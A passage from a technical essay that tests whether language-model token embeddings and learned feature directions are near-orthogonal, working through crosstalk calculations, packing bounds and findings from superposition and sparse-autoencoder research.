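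Even in the low group, a bundle of tokens would decode worse than the random-vector formulas predict. If the cosines in Llama 2 7B average exactly zero, their standard deviation is 0.032. With 50 tokens in the sum and random signs, the crosstalk would then have a standard deviation of 0.23 instead of the predicted 0.11, and about 450 absent tokens would pass the threshold of ½. Guha also found that the distributions lie slightly to the right of zero. A mean cosine of 0.01 would add 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the average score of every absent token. Raising the threshold can correct for this if the number of stored tokens is known.

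### Sharing one matrix between input and output

Many small models save parameters by using one matrix for both the token embeddings and the unembedding, a practice called weight tying. Nearly all of the high-ε models in Guha's survey do this. These models also tend to be narrow, but width can't fully explain their high ε. Of the five models with 2,048 dimensions, the two with tied matrices have ε values of 0.21 and 0.28, while the three with separate matrices have values between 0.06 and 0.08.

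Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tied matrices resemble the output matrices of comparable untied models more than those models' input matrices, because gradients from the output dominate early in training. Scaling up the gradients from the input reduced this bias, which is evidence that the imbalance causes it. The drift of rare tokens, described earlier for hidden states, also begins in the output vectors, so a tied matrix would pass it on to the input embeddings.

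Guha's comparison of untied models is consistent with this account. A token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, and the two matrices have noticeably different distributions of cosines. In tied models, the embeddings resemble the output matrices of untied models. A near-orthogonal input matrix is therefore no evidence that the output matrix, which the network compares with its final hidden states, is also near-orthogonal.

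Tying does not explain all the variation in ε. It is high in the two GPT-OSS models, which have separate matrices, and low in the larger Gemma models, whose matrices are tied. All Gemma 2 models have tied matrices, but ε is 0.40 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.09 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Shravan (2026) also reports in *Kronecker Embeddings* that GPT-OSS-120B stands out, with embeddings about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic of six models. The six include Llama-3.2-1B, which has a higher ε than GPT-OSS-120B in Guha's survey (0.28 against 0.23). The two measures evidently capture different properties, so the factor of 60 does not represent a difference in typical cosines.

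### Near-twins in the vocabulary

The distributions in Guha's survey have a longer tail on the right, which consists largely of related tokens. Some tokens are the nearest neighbour of many others, often more than ten. Most of these clusters contain variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Words related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", are less similar. Guha suggests that they may each lean towards a common "animal" direction rather than towards each other, but calls this speculative.

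Shravan found the same kind of cluster in six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. A word's nearest neighbours were mostly the same word with different capitalisation, a leading space or a punctuation mark. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, all five nearest neighbours of "run" were variants of this kind rather than "running", "runner" or "ran". Shravan subtracted the average embedding before comparing, so these clusters do not come from a shared mean direction.

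These clusters make the vocabulary resemble the earlier codebook of near-twins, so a sum that contains "run" also raises the score of "Run". The size of this error depends on the cosines between embeddings in the same cluster, which ε does not measure.

The threshold ε can't reliably separate meaningful similarity from incidental similarity, which is what Guha intends it to do. In any normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token would therefore have about 730 others above the threshold even if all the vectors were random. Luisto found that the cosine distributions of real embeddings, after rescaling, look much like a normal curve, so most pairs above the threshold may be there by chance.

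Language models evidently don't need near-orthogonal input vectors to predict well, at least at the scale of GPT-2. Shravan replaced the learned embedding table with a fixed code built from each token's bytes and their positions, followed by one learned matrix. Tokens with similar spelling therefore have similar vectors, even when the words are unrelated, such as "nation" and "notion". In three runs of a GPT-2-sized model, validation loss was 2.5% lower than with learned embeddings. Some of this gain may come from the separate output matrix that the byte code requires, since the baseline used a tied matrix, and given what Lopardo and colleagues found about tying.

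### Does training pack vectors better than chance?

Guha goes on to estimate how many near-orthogonal directions fit into a model's space. The starting point is a formula derived from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma:

N ≤ exp(dε²/C)

Here ε is the largest cosine allowed between any two vectors, and C is a constant. For Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, the proven constant C = 8 gives 8 directions. Guha then drew each set of random vectors 1,000 times and kept the draw with the smallest maximum cosine. These data gave C ≈ 3.03, which raises the limit to 277. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concludes that training produces far tighter arrangements than chance allows.

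The conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula and the survey define ε differently. The formula requires that no pair exceed ε, but the survey's ε describes the bulk of the distribution, and pairs of related tokens in the tail exceed it.

The error is clear when we apply the same procedure to random vectors. A random codebook with 32,000 vectors and d = 4,096 has a mean cosine of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so its measured ε is 0.031. With C = 3.03, the formula then allows fewer than four vectors. By this reasoning, random vectors would also be packed thousands of times more tightly than chance allows. The limit is the same in every dimension because ε = 2/√d makes dε² equal to 4.

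Llama 2 7B's token embeddings are less orthogonal than random vectors. Their ε of 0.0645 is about twice the random value. Whatever the split between mean and standard deviation, this ε implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.029, compared with 0.016 for random vectors.

The numbers are also small because the lemma gives only a weak lower bound on how many vectors fit. Luisto shows that with a tolerance of 1/3 in 768 dimensions, it guarantees only 13 vectors, although the 768 coordinate axes are exactly orthogonal. Similarly, 4,096 dimensions hold 4,096 orthogonal vectors, far more than 8 or 277.

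Guha's other experiment measures something real. Starting from random vectors, Guha used gradient descent to push down the largest cosines, for up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions. The results fit a formula that depends on the number of vectors per dimension:

ε = √(C ln(N/d)/d), with C ≈ 1.29

At N = 32,000 and d = 4,096, deliberate placement can reduce the largest cosine to about 0.025, roughly 70% below the best random draws, which reach about 0.088. But language models are trained to predict text, and that objective doesn't directly penalise the largest cosine between embeddings.

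The estimate of 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B comes from a version of this formula with four fitted constants, extrapolated to more than a thousand times as many vectors as the experiment contained. The one-constant version gives 2.2 billion for the same model, even though the two versions agree to within about 3% on the largest cosine at N = 32,000. Guha warns that absolute capacities are unreliable, that they describe how many directions could fit rather than how many a model uses, and that applying the results for embeddings to feature directions is a hypothesis. These objections don't affect the measured distributions or the packing experiment, but they leave the claim that trained embeddings beat chance unsupported.

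### How close random placement comes to the best possible

A geometric argument implies that random placement is already nearly optimal. The directions whose cosine with a given vector exceeds ε form a cap on the sphere. For small ε, the sphere's area divided by the cap's area is roughly exp(dε²/2), which suggests that the largest cosine among N vectors must be at least about √(2 ln N/d). For N = 32,000 and d = 4,096, this is 0.071, close to the cosine between a typical random vector and its nearest neighbour.

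However, caps of this size may overlap, because two vectors with a cosine of exactly ε meet the requirement even though their caps share many directions. The calculation gives a minimum for how many vectors can fit, since one can keep adding vectors outside the existing caps until the caps cover the sphere. More might fit. Luisto derives a valid upper limit from caps with half the angle, which cannot overlap, but this limit is too loose to be useful. For exactly orthogonal vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it allows about 10⁶¹⁸, when the correct number is 4,096.

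An explicit construction achieves lower cosines than the cap formula suggests are possible. It combines the 4,096 coordinate axes with 4,096 mutually orthogonal vectors whose components are all +1/64 or −1/64. (Such sets exist whenever the dimension is a power of two.) Each axis has a cosine of ±1/64 with each of the added vectors, so no two of the 8,192 vectors have a cosine above 0.016 in magnitude. For that many vectors, the cap formula gives 0.066, and a random codebook typically has a largest cosine of 0.087.

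The Welch bound gives a lower limit that holds for every arrangement. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use it as a benchmark for trained vectors. For N unit vectors in d dimensions, with N at least d, the largest cosine satisfies

μ ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1)))

For 32,000 vectors and d = 4,096, the limit is 0.0146, so Guha's optimised vectors, at 0.025, come much closer to it than random ones. The square of this limit, 0.00021, is also a lower limit on the average squared cosine over all pairs. Random vectors average 1/d = 0.00024, so they are close to optimal for the average squared cosine but far from optimal for the largest cosine.

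The guarantee that decoding works for every set of items depends on the largest cosine, so a better arrangement of the vectors could extend it considerably. Crosstalk with random signs depends mainly on the average squared cosine, which training could barely reduce below the level of random vectors but could make much larger.

Optimised vectors have a lower maximum cosine than random ones, but this advantage seems to shrink as the codebook grows. For 10¹³ vectors in 8,192 dimensions, Guha's four-constant fit gives a maximum cosine 22% lower for optimised vectors than for random ones, while the one-constant fit gives one 45% lower. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the data.

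### Overlaps in the output layer

Liu and colleagues measured how the similarity of output vectors changes with a model's width, d. They averaged the squared cosine over all pairs of rows in each model's unembedding matrix, using OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They report that this average roughly follows 1/d, as expected of random vectors, but they describe the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them.

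An average squared cosine that shrinks in proportion to 1/d need not equal 1/d. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and output vectors, so Luisto's figures for the input embeddings apply to both. They imply an average squared cosine of 0.076 for GPT-2 small and 0.098 for GPT-2 medium, which are 58 and 100 times 1/d. The wider model has the higher average. A shared mean direction explains the high averages, since the average squared cosine can't be lower than the square of the mean cosine.

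The three smallest Qwen2.5 models also use tied matrices. Guha's values of ε set a minimum of ε²/5 on their average squared cosine:

| Model | d | Minimum average squared cosine | Multiple of 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.026 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.014 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.009 | 18 |

These minimum values fall slightly faster than 1/d, which agrees with the reported trend, but they are about 20 times the values expected for random vectors. The output vectors of wider models can therefore become less similar at the expected rate without being near-orthogonal by the standard of hyperdimensional computing.

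Liu and colleagues suggest one reason for positive cosines between output vectors. After "I like", both "cats" and "dogs" are plausible, so training moves their output vectors towards each other. When they derive a link between squared overlaps and a model's loss, they treat the resulting average cosine as a small positive constant and assume small cosines throughout. GPT-2's mean of 0.27 makes that assumption questionable. They also fitted the loss of the four families against width, and its width-dependent part falls as d to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. This is compatible with their account, but the loss could depend on width for other reasons, and the fit does not measure angles directly.

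Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence that training can improve on random placement comes from a toy network that compresses a list of up to 10,240 features into a much shorter vector and then reconstructs it. When they set the training to favour superposition, the vectors for frequent features had an average squared cosine close to the Welch limit. For features of similar frequency, the cosines also varied less in size than those of random vectors, which means fewer large overlaps. The vectors for rare features had much larger overlaps with one another. Features in this network appear independently of one another, unlike words in a text.

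## Are learned feature directions near-orthogonal when features occur together?

Most theory about feature directions assumes that features are independent, as they were in Liu and colleagues' toy network. In real text, "December" and "Christmas" appear in the same passages far more often than they would by chance. A network that stores both words can make use of this correlation, and the resulting directions need not be near-orthogonal.

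### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and co-authors introduced toy networks like that of Liu and colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each of the N feature values is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into a vector h with fewer than N components and tries to restore them:

h = f₁w₁ + … + f_N w_N

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the learned direction of feature i, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Apart from the offset and the ReLU, this is dot-product decoding of a bundle, using vectors learned in training.

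When features were rare and independent, the network spread their directions apart into opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. For example, two features can share a single dimension if they have the directions +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and are read as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Each is read perfectly when it occurs alone, but if both have the value 1, they cancel and both readings are 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that the share of the variance left unexplained by the ReLU readout vanishes as the features become rarer, whereas a linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance unexplained.

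This result depends on how often the two features coincide. Suppose each is either 0 or 1 and is present in 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the errors amount to about 1% of each feature's variance. If each is present in half of the inputs that contain the other, the errors rise to about 50%, and if they never coincide, there are no errors. This fits what Elhage and co-authors found when they varied the correlations between features. Features that rarely occurred together tended to become opposite pairs, while features that often occurred together took orthogonal directions if there was room and otherwise lay side by side.

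### When crosstalk helps

The dot product that reads feature i has two parts:

wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first is the signal and the second is crosstalk, which interpretability researchers call interference. Let a be ‖wᵢ‖², V the variance of fᵢ, and I the interference. Without the ReLU, and with an offset that removes any constant error, the mean squared error is

(1 − a)² V − 2(1 − a) Cov(fᵢ, I) + Var(I)

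If the features are independent, the covariance in the middle term is zero. The last term is then the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² Var(fⱼ), so every non-zero cosine adds error, and keeping the squared cosines small reduces it. Correlated features can make the covariance positive, and interference then lowers the error as long as a is below 1, which means the vectors must be shorter than unit length.

An example with three features in two dimensions makes this concrete. Let the features be the numbers of cats, dogs and pets in a text, and suppose that all pets are cats or dogs, so pets = cats + dogs. Give each feature a vector with squared length 2/3. Place the pets vector between the other two, at 60° to each, which puts cats and dogs 120° apart. The dot products are +1/3 between pets and either animal, and −1/3 between cats and dogs. For a text with two cats and one dog, the readings are

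- cats: ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 3 = 2
- dogs: ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 + ⅓ × 3 = 1
- pets: ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 2 + ⅓ × 1 = 3

All three values are exact, even though every pair of directions has a cosine of +0.5 or −0.5. The shortened vectors leave out one-third of each value, and interference adds it back.

Reversing the pets vector makes all the cosines negative without changing their sizes, and the readings change to 0 cats, −1 dogs and 1 pet. The incoherence μ is 0.5 in both arrangements, so it cannot distinguish the working one from the failing one. The working arrangement also depends on every pet being a cat or a dog. For a text with three pets that are neither, the readings for cats and dogs are 1 each instead of 0.

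### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested whether networks use this effect on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each training example records only which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the 2022 network to compress and restore about 1.6 million such lists. The features in this set-up are known, unlike those in a language model, so their directions don't have to be estimated.

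Their theory generalises the pet example. If the feature values vary in no more than d independent ways, a linear network can restore all of them exactly. The interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the missing part of the signal, and the squared lengths of all the vectors add up to d. Filtering out interference with a ReLU instead requires vectors of about unit length, so their squared lengths add up to about N. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and about 10,000. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the arrangement that exploits correlations.

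Real text does not fit exactly into d dimensions. The leftover variation produces false positives like the phantom cat and dog, but a negative offset with a ReLU can suppress many of them, so the two mechanisms can work together. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical account of when each dominates.

They first trained the network on 12 artificial features with correlations arranged in a circle, like those of months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the directions formed the same circle that a purely linear network finds. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the network arranged the directions in opposite pairs instead and used the ReLU to filter out the interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction.

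On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning, with separate clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as expected from the argument about vector lengths. The evidence is mainly two-dimensional maps that place similar vectors near each other. These maps show which words are neighbours but not the cosines between them, so they cannot be used to measure how far a typical pair's cosine departs from 1/√d.

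January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the leading principal components of both the data and the learned directions arrange the months in a circle. No two month directions were orthogonal, even though the network had 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder trained to recover the months still explained 98% of their variance.

The network relied almost entirely on context to reconstruct some words. Given "Beatles" alone, it barely reconstructed the word, but in real passages it explained over half of the variance of that word and of the band members' surnames. Interference improved the reading in 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles". In hyperdimensional computing, by contrast, an item is easiest to read on its own because no other items in the sum interfere with it.

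Most words, unlike the months, could not be recovered linearly. In a network with 800 dimensions and with a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the overlapping features of only the 522 most frequent words, about 5% of the vocabulary. Another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder, and the remaining 5,400 or so apparently missed the threshold either way. Interference also helped some of the words that needed the ReLU.

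Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still grouped by meaning, so the clusters don't show that the network stores their members well. A network may encode that a word belongs with chemistry without encoding which chemistry word it is.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a second text collection and in a small transformer. But they trained the transformer to report which words had already appeared in the passage, which is close to the original task. The experiments therefore show a mechanism that could operate in language models, but not how much of those models' geometry it explains.

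### Circles that do not come from co-occurrence

A circle of feature directions can also form when features do not occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once. The network represented each number by sines and cosines, which trace out circles.

In a second task, a network had to state the compass direction from one American city to another. A linear probe on its city vectors correctly predicted the coordinates of held-out cities. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions in these vectors that carried the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they instead removed only those directions, it fell to 22%.

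Here the similarity between the vectors for nearby cities reflects distance, which the network uses in its computation. This resembles the deliberate choice in hyperdimensional computing to give similar temperatures similar vectors. The high cosines between such vectors do not show that separate features share space, and forcing the vectors to be orthogonal would destroy the information about distance.

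### Groups that interfere only among themselves

If related features overlap only with one another, a codebook may consist of small groups that are orthogonal to each other. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural interference, which reflects relations between features, from incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space. Its example of structural interference has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, with cosines of −0.5, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis, so the two groups don't interfere with each other.

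To see when such groups form, they use a measure from the 2022 work, the share of a dimension that each feature occupies:

sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all others has a share of 1. Rock, paper and scissors each have a share of 2/3, and heads and tails each have a share of 1/2. The shares total 3, the number of dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that the directions fall into groups of this kind whenever the shares add up to exactly d. The proof uses the matrix F = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. By a standard inequality, each share is at most wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. These upper bounds add up to the rank of F, which is at most d. If the shares add up to d, each share must therefore equal its upper bound, which happens only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so features can overlap only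 if their directions have the same eigenvalue.

This does not guarantee that any two features are orthogonal, because all features may have the same eigenvalue and form one group that fills the whole space. The shares totalled close to d in 3,200 training runs of the toy model with 1,024 features, but random vectors would also come close when d is small. The shares of 1,024 random unit vectors would total about 15.8 in 16 dimensions but only about 342 in 512 dimensions, so the result is more informative in 512 dimensions.

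The features in these runs were also uncorrelated, so any groups that formed were incidental. An orthogonal group in a real network would therefore not by itself show that its members are related. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed only in toy models that the shares add up to d.

### Does the data fix the arrangement?

If correlations in the data determine the directions, networks trained from different random starting points should learn the same arrangement. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their networks had to compress evidence for N classes into d dimensions and identify the class with the most evidence.

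They created three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, inputs for two classes were paired so that they became active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbours were often active together. For each kind, they trained ten networks, listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each network, and calculated the correlation between the lists from different networks.

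| Classes N | Dimensions d | Independent | Paired | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Correlations that linked all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, whereas pairing had a modest effect in the larger networks. With independent inputs the classes are interchangeable, so one would expect a value near zero. Something other than input correlation seems to contribute the 0.17.

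Stevinson and colleagues found that paired classes ended up at right angles, whereas words from the same context clustered together in Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the arrangements they found to interference avoidance, meaning that classes often active together take directions that interfere little with each other.

The two tasks probably explain the difference. A network that restores a list of words can use "December" as evidence for "Christmas". But in a network that has to decide which of two active classes has more evidence, letting one class raise the other's score would only make the comparison harder. Whether co-occurring features become similar or orthogonal thus depends on the task as well as the correlation. Predicting the next word involves both guessing from context and choosing between related alternatives, so neither experiment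 establishes how a language model arranges such features.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow final layer. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had more similar directions, and this pattern recurred across training runs. But when they started from a network already trained on millions of images, it classified the same ten classes almost perfectly. The directions were then about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run. The researchers suggest that the earlier pattern reflected which classes the network confused with one another.

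### Cosines between estimated directions

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for estimating a language model's feature directions. For each feature, the autoencoder has an encoder vector, which it uses to detect the feature in a hidden state, and a decoder vector, which it adds when rebuilding the state. The decoder vectors correspond to the codebook. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also recommends using the decoder vectors to judge whether two features are redundant, arguing that the encoder vectors mainly reflect the need to keep few features active.

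*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses autoencoders that process the hidden states of all layers together, and compares the cosines between their decoder vectors with those between an equal number of random vectors. The learned distribution has slightly heavier tails and is shifted slightly toward positive cosines, but few pairs have large positive cosines. By this measure, most estimated directions come close to satisfying the near-orthogonality assumption of hyperdimensional computing. As with token embeddings, though, even a small positive shift matters when many vectors are summed.

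In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li and co-authors calculated how much the full set of decoder vectors varies along each principal component. For random vectors, these variances follow a known distribution. For the learned vectors, they fell roughly as a power law, more steeply than those of the hidden states, so the learned directions are anisotropic.

How much this matters depends on how steeply the variance falls across components. For centred unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, if the variance along the k-th component is proportional to 1/√k, the effective dimension is about 1,800 and the typical cosine rises only from 0.016 to 0.024. If the variance falls as 1/k, the effective dimension is about 48 and the typical cosine is 0.14. The first case would look much like the slightly widened distribution of the multi-layer autoencoders, so the two findings are compatible.

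Nearest-neighbour results need a different baseline. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. It compares 16,384 directions learned from the effect of that addition with the directions of an autoencoder for the original model. The largest cosine for each new direction averages 0.071 in 3,584 dimensions. The paper compares this average with an expected value of about 0 and concludes that the two sets of directions are weakly aligned.

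The expected cosine of a single random pair is zero, though, while the largest of thousands of random cosines is well above zero. If the original model's dictionary also has 16,384 directions, the largest cosine would have a mean of about 0.067 and a median of 0.066 by chance. The reported medians are between 0.066 and 0.067, so almost all of the new directions are about as close to the old ones as random vectors would be. Two or three in each set are much closer, with a cosine above 0.7.

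*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) relates angles to co-occurrence more directly. It compares two GPT-2 autoencoders, one with 768 directions and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounts for 87% of the variation in how similarly the two features activate. Many of these pairs may be one feature that both autoencoders found, so the result doesn't show that different features with similar contexts have similar directions.

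### How an autoencoder changes correlated features

Near-random cosines may also come from the autoencoder itself. Its vectors usually start random, and they stay near-orthogonal if training moves them little. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, Korznikov and co-authors (2026) kept autoencoder directions near their random starting values and still got scores close to those of fully trained autoencoders on several common tests. Good scores and near-orthogonal directions therefore don't establish that the network's own features are near-orthogonal.

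Correlated features cause a more specific error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al., 2025) studies autoencoders with fewer directions than features. In its simplest case, a child feature occurs only when a parent feature does, as "dog" might with "animal". If the autoencoder has a single direction, its error is lowest when that direction lies between the parent's direction and the sum of the parent's and child's directions. This is because representing both features imperfectly gives a lower error than representing only one of them well.

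Suppose the true parent and child directions, p and c, are orthogonal unit vectors, and the child is present in a fraction q of the parent's occurrences. The best single direction is then tilted from p towards c by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2q/(1 − q). Its cosine with c is 0.11 for q = 10%, 0.29 for q = 25% and 0.53 for q = 50%.

This error can make orthogonal features look similar. If two estimated directions both tilt by this amount towards the same missing feature, their cosine is sin²θ, or 0.28 for q = 50%, even if all the true directions are orthogonal. Merging has the opposite effect, because if the autoencoder combines two features with a cosine of 0.9 into one, the most similar pair disappears from the list. The measured cosines can therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the distribution alone.

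A larger autoencoder can help. Chanin and co-authors found that an autoencoder with enough directions recovered the true features in their artificial data despite the correlations. In a language model, however, nobody knows how many directions are enough. Researchers have also found that broad features in small autoencoders split into narrower ones in larger autoencoders.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, provide evidence that the estimates are more stable than this suggests. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some broad features disappeared as the autoencoders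 grew, then returned in still larger ones.

Agreement between autoencoders makes it less likely that the directions are accidents of training. It is weaker evidence about the angles between them, because autoencoders trained on the same text can make the same error with the same correlated features. Agreement across different texts is more convincing because the correlations differ. But Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate two features that always occur together in its data.

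Their theory doesn't require near-orthogonal directions either. It assumes that combinations of up to 2K directions never cancel too much. If v holds the weights of such a combination and the matrix A holds the directions, the length of Av must be at least γ times the length of v, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the smallest possible length of Av is √(1 − |c|) times the length of v. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 therefore still meets the condition if γ is 0.3.

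## How wrong do the estimates become when the assumption fails?

The size of the error depends on which condition fails and on how one reads the sum. The calculations below use the earlier example of 32,000 unit vectors in d = 4,096 dimensions and sums of K = 50 items. With random vectors, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.11, and a threshold of ½ accepts an absent item in about one sum out of eleven.

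### A shared mean direction

Give every item vector the same component a along a unit vector m, and let the rest be random and orthogonal to m:

xᵢ = a m + √(1 − a²) zᵢ

The average cosine between two items is c = a². Each stored item adds c to the score of every other item, so the average scores are

- absent items: Kc
- stored items: 1 + (K − 1)c

The gap between them is 1 − c. The crosstalk from the random parts shrinks by the same factor, to (1 − c)√(K/d), so the ratio of the gap to the crosstalk is the same as for random vectors.

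With c = 0.25 and K = 50, absent items score 12.5 on average and stored items 13.25, with a spread of 0.083. A threshold of ½ therefore accepts every item in the codebook, while a threshold of 12.875 works as well as ½ does for random vectors. Setting this threshold requires knowing K, the number of stored items. A miscount of two items shifts the correct threshold by 0.5, which is more than half the gap between the two averages. Ranking items by score needs no such correction.

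The ranking survives only if the shared component really is equal in all items. Let aⱼ be its size in item j, with average a and standard deviation τ. An absent item's score then contains aⱼ × Ka, so scores vary between absent items by Kaτ. This error grows with K, whereas ordinary crosstalk grows with √K. For a = 0.5 and a variation of 10% (τ = 0.05), the two compare as follows:

| Items K | Ordinary crosstalk | Spread from the unequal component |
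|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.083 | 1.25 |

The gap between present and absent items is still 0.75. At K = 10, about 7% of absent items pass a threshold at the midpoint of that gap, and at K = 50 the spread is larger than the gap.

Much smaller variations are enough to cause errors. Suppose someone adds one constant vector to 32,000 random hypervectors and rescales them to unit length, with c = 0.25 as before. The random parts are not exactly orthogonal to the constant vector, so the shared component varies by about 0.01, or 2%. At K = 50 the resulting spread is 0.25, and about 8% of absent items pass even the best single threshold. The spread is proportional to K/√d, so d must grow as K² to keep it constant. Someone who knows m and the individual aⱼ can remove the error by giving each item its own threshold.

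Luisto measured a mean cosine of 0.27 between token embeddings in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of 0.054. At these values, a sum of 50 tokens would be unreadable by this method whether or not the shared component is equal in all tokens. If it is equal, the remaining cosines produce a spread of 0.38, about half the gap of 0.73. If it is unequal and causes as much of the measured variation as it can, the spread is about 1.7.

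### Uneven variance

Now let the vectors be centred on zero but spread unevenly, with covariance matrix Σ and an average squared length of 1, so that tr Σ = 1. For two independent vectors x and y,

E[(x · y)²] = E[xᵀΣx] = tr(Σ²) = 1/D

where D is the effective dimension. The variances of K independent crosstalk terms add up, which gives a standard deviation of √(K/D). The number of components, d, no longer appears, so D takes its place in the Gaussian estimate:

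| Effective dimension D | Crosstalk at K = 50 | Absent items above ½ | Largest K at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 25 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 400 | 10 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 1,800 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 7,700 | 1 |

Coskun and colleagues measured centred hidden states with 17 to 50 effective dimensions, which puts them below the last row. If these states were used as a codebook of this size, not even one item could be read reliably.

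The effective dimension D gives the correct average size of the crosstalk, but the last two columns also assume a bell curve, which requires many directions to contribute. The earlier vectors, with +64 or −64 in one coordinate and ordinary values in the other 4,095, don't meet this requirement. The large coordinate supplies half of each squared length, so D is 4 and the formula gives crosstalk of 3.5 at K = 50. If the signs of the 50 stored items add up to S, the scores of absent items form two clumps, at about S/2 for items with a positive sign and about −S/2 for items with a negative sign. In 11% of sums the signs cancel exactly, so the large coordinate contributes nothing and the ranking is as good as for random vectors. In the other sums, many absent items outrank stored items of the opposite sign.

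Vectors with few effective dimensions also vary more in length. If they are normally distributed with D effective dimensions, the standard deviation of their squared lengths is √(2/D) of the mean, or 14% at D = 100 and 2% at D = 4,096.

### Sets of similar items

For any unit vectors, an absent item's score is the number of stored items, K, times its average cosine with them. A threshold of ½ therefore rejects the item only if that average is below 1/(2K), which is 0.01 for 50 stored items.

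Suppose a codebook contains clusters of related items, with a cosine of 0.1 between items in the same cluster, and the sum consists of 10 items from one cluster. Each absent member of that cluster then scores 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, which is what a stored item would score if all the items were orthogonal. The stored items score 1.9, so ranking still separates them. But if the sum also contains one unrelated item, that item scores 1.0 and ties with the absent cluster members. With 20 cluster members in the sum, the absent ones score 2.0 and rank above the unrelated item, so neither a single threshold nor the ranking can recover the set.

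The usual summary measures barely reflect this problem. If the 32,000 items form 160 such clusters of 200, the typical cosine between two items rises only from 0.0156 to 0.0175, which is equivalent to the effective dimension falling to about 3,300. The previous formula then gives a limit of about 33 items, but the limit for sets drawn from a single cluster is four.

The calculation treats all cosines within a cluster as equal. Real clusters contain near-duplicates, which cause errors at much smaller K, and real sets usually mix several topics. When fifty items are spread over five clusters, an item that belongs to one of those clusters but not to the set still scores 1.0. The score drops to 0.1 when each of the fifty items comes from a different cluster.

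### Unequal lengths

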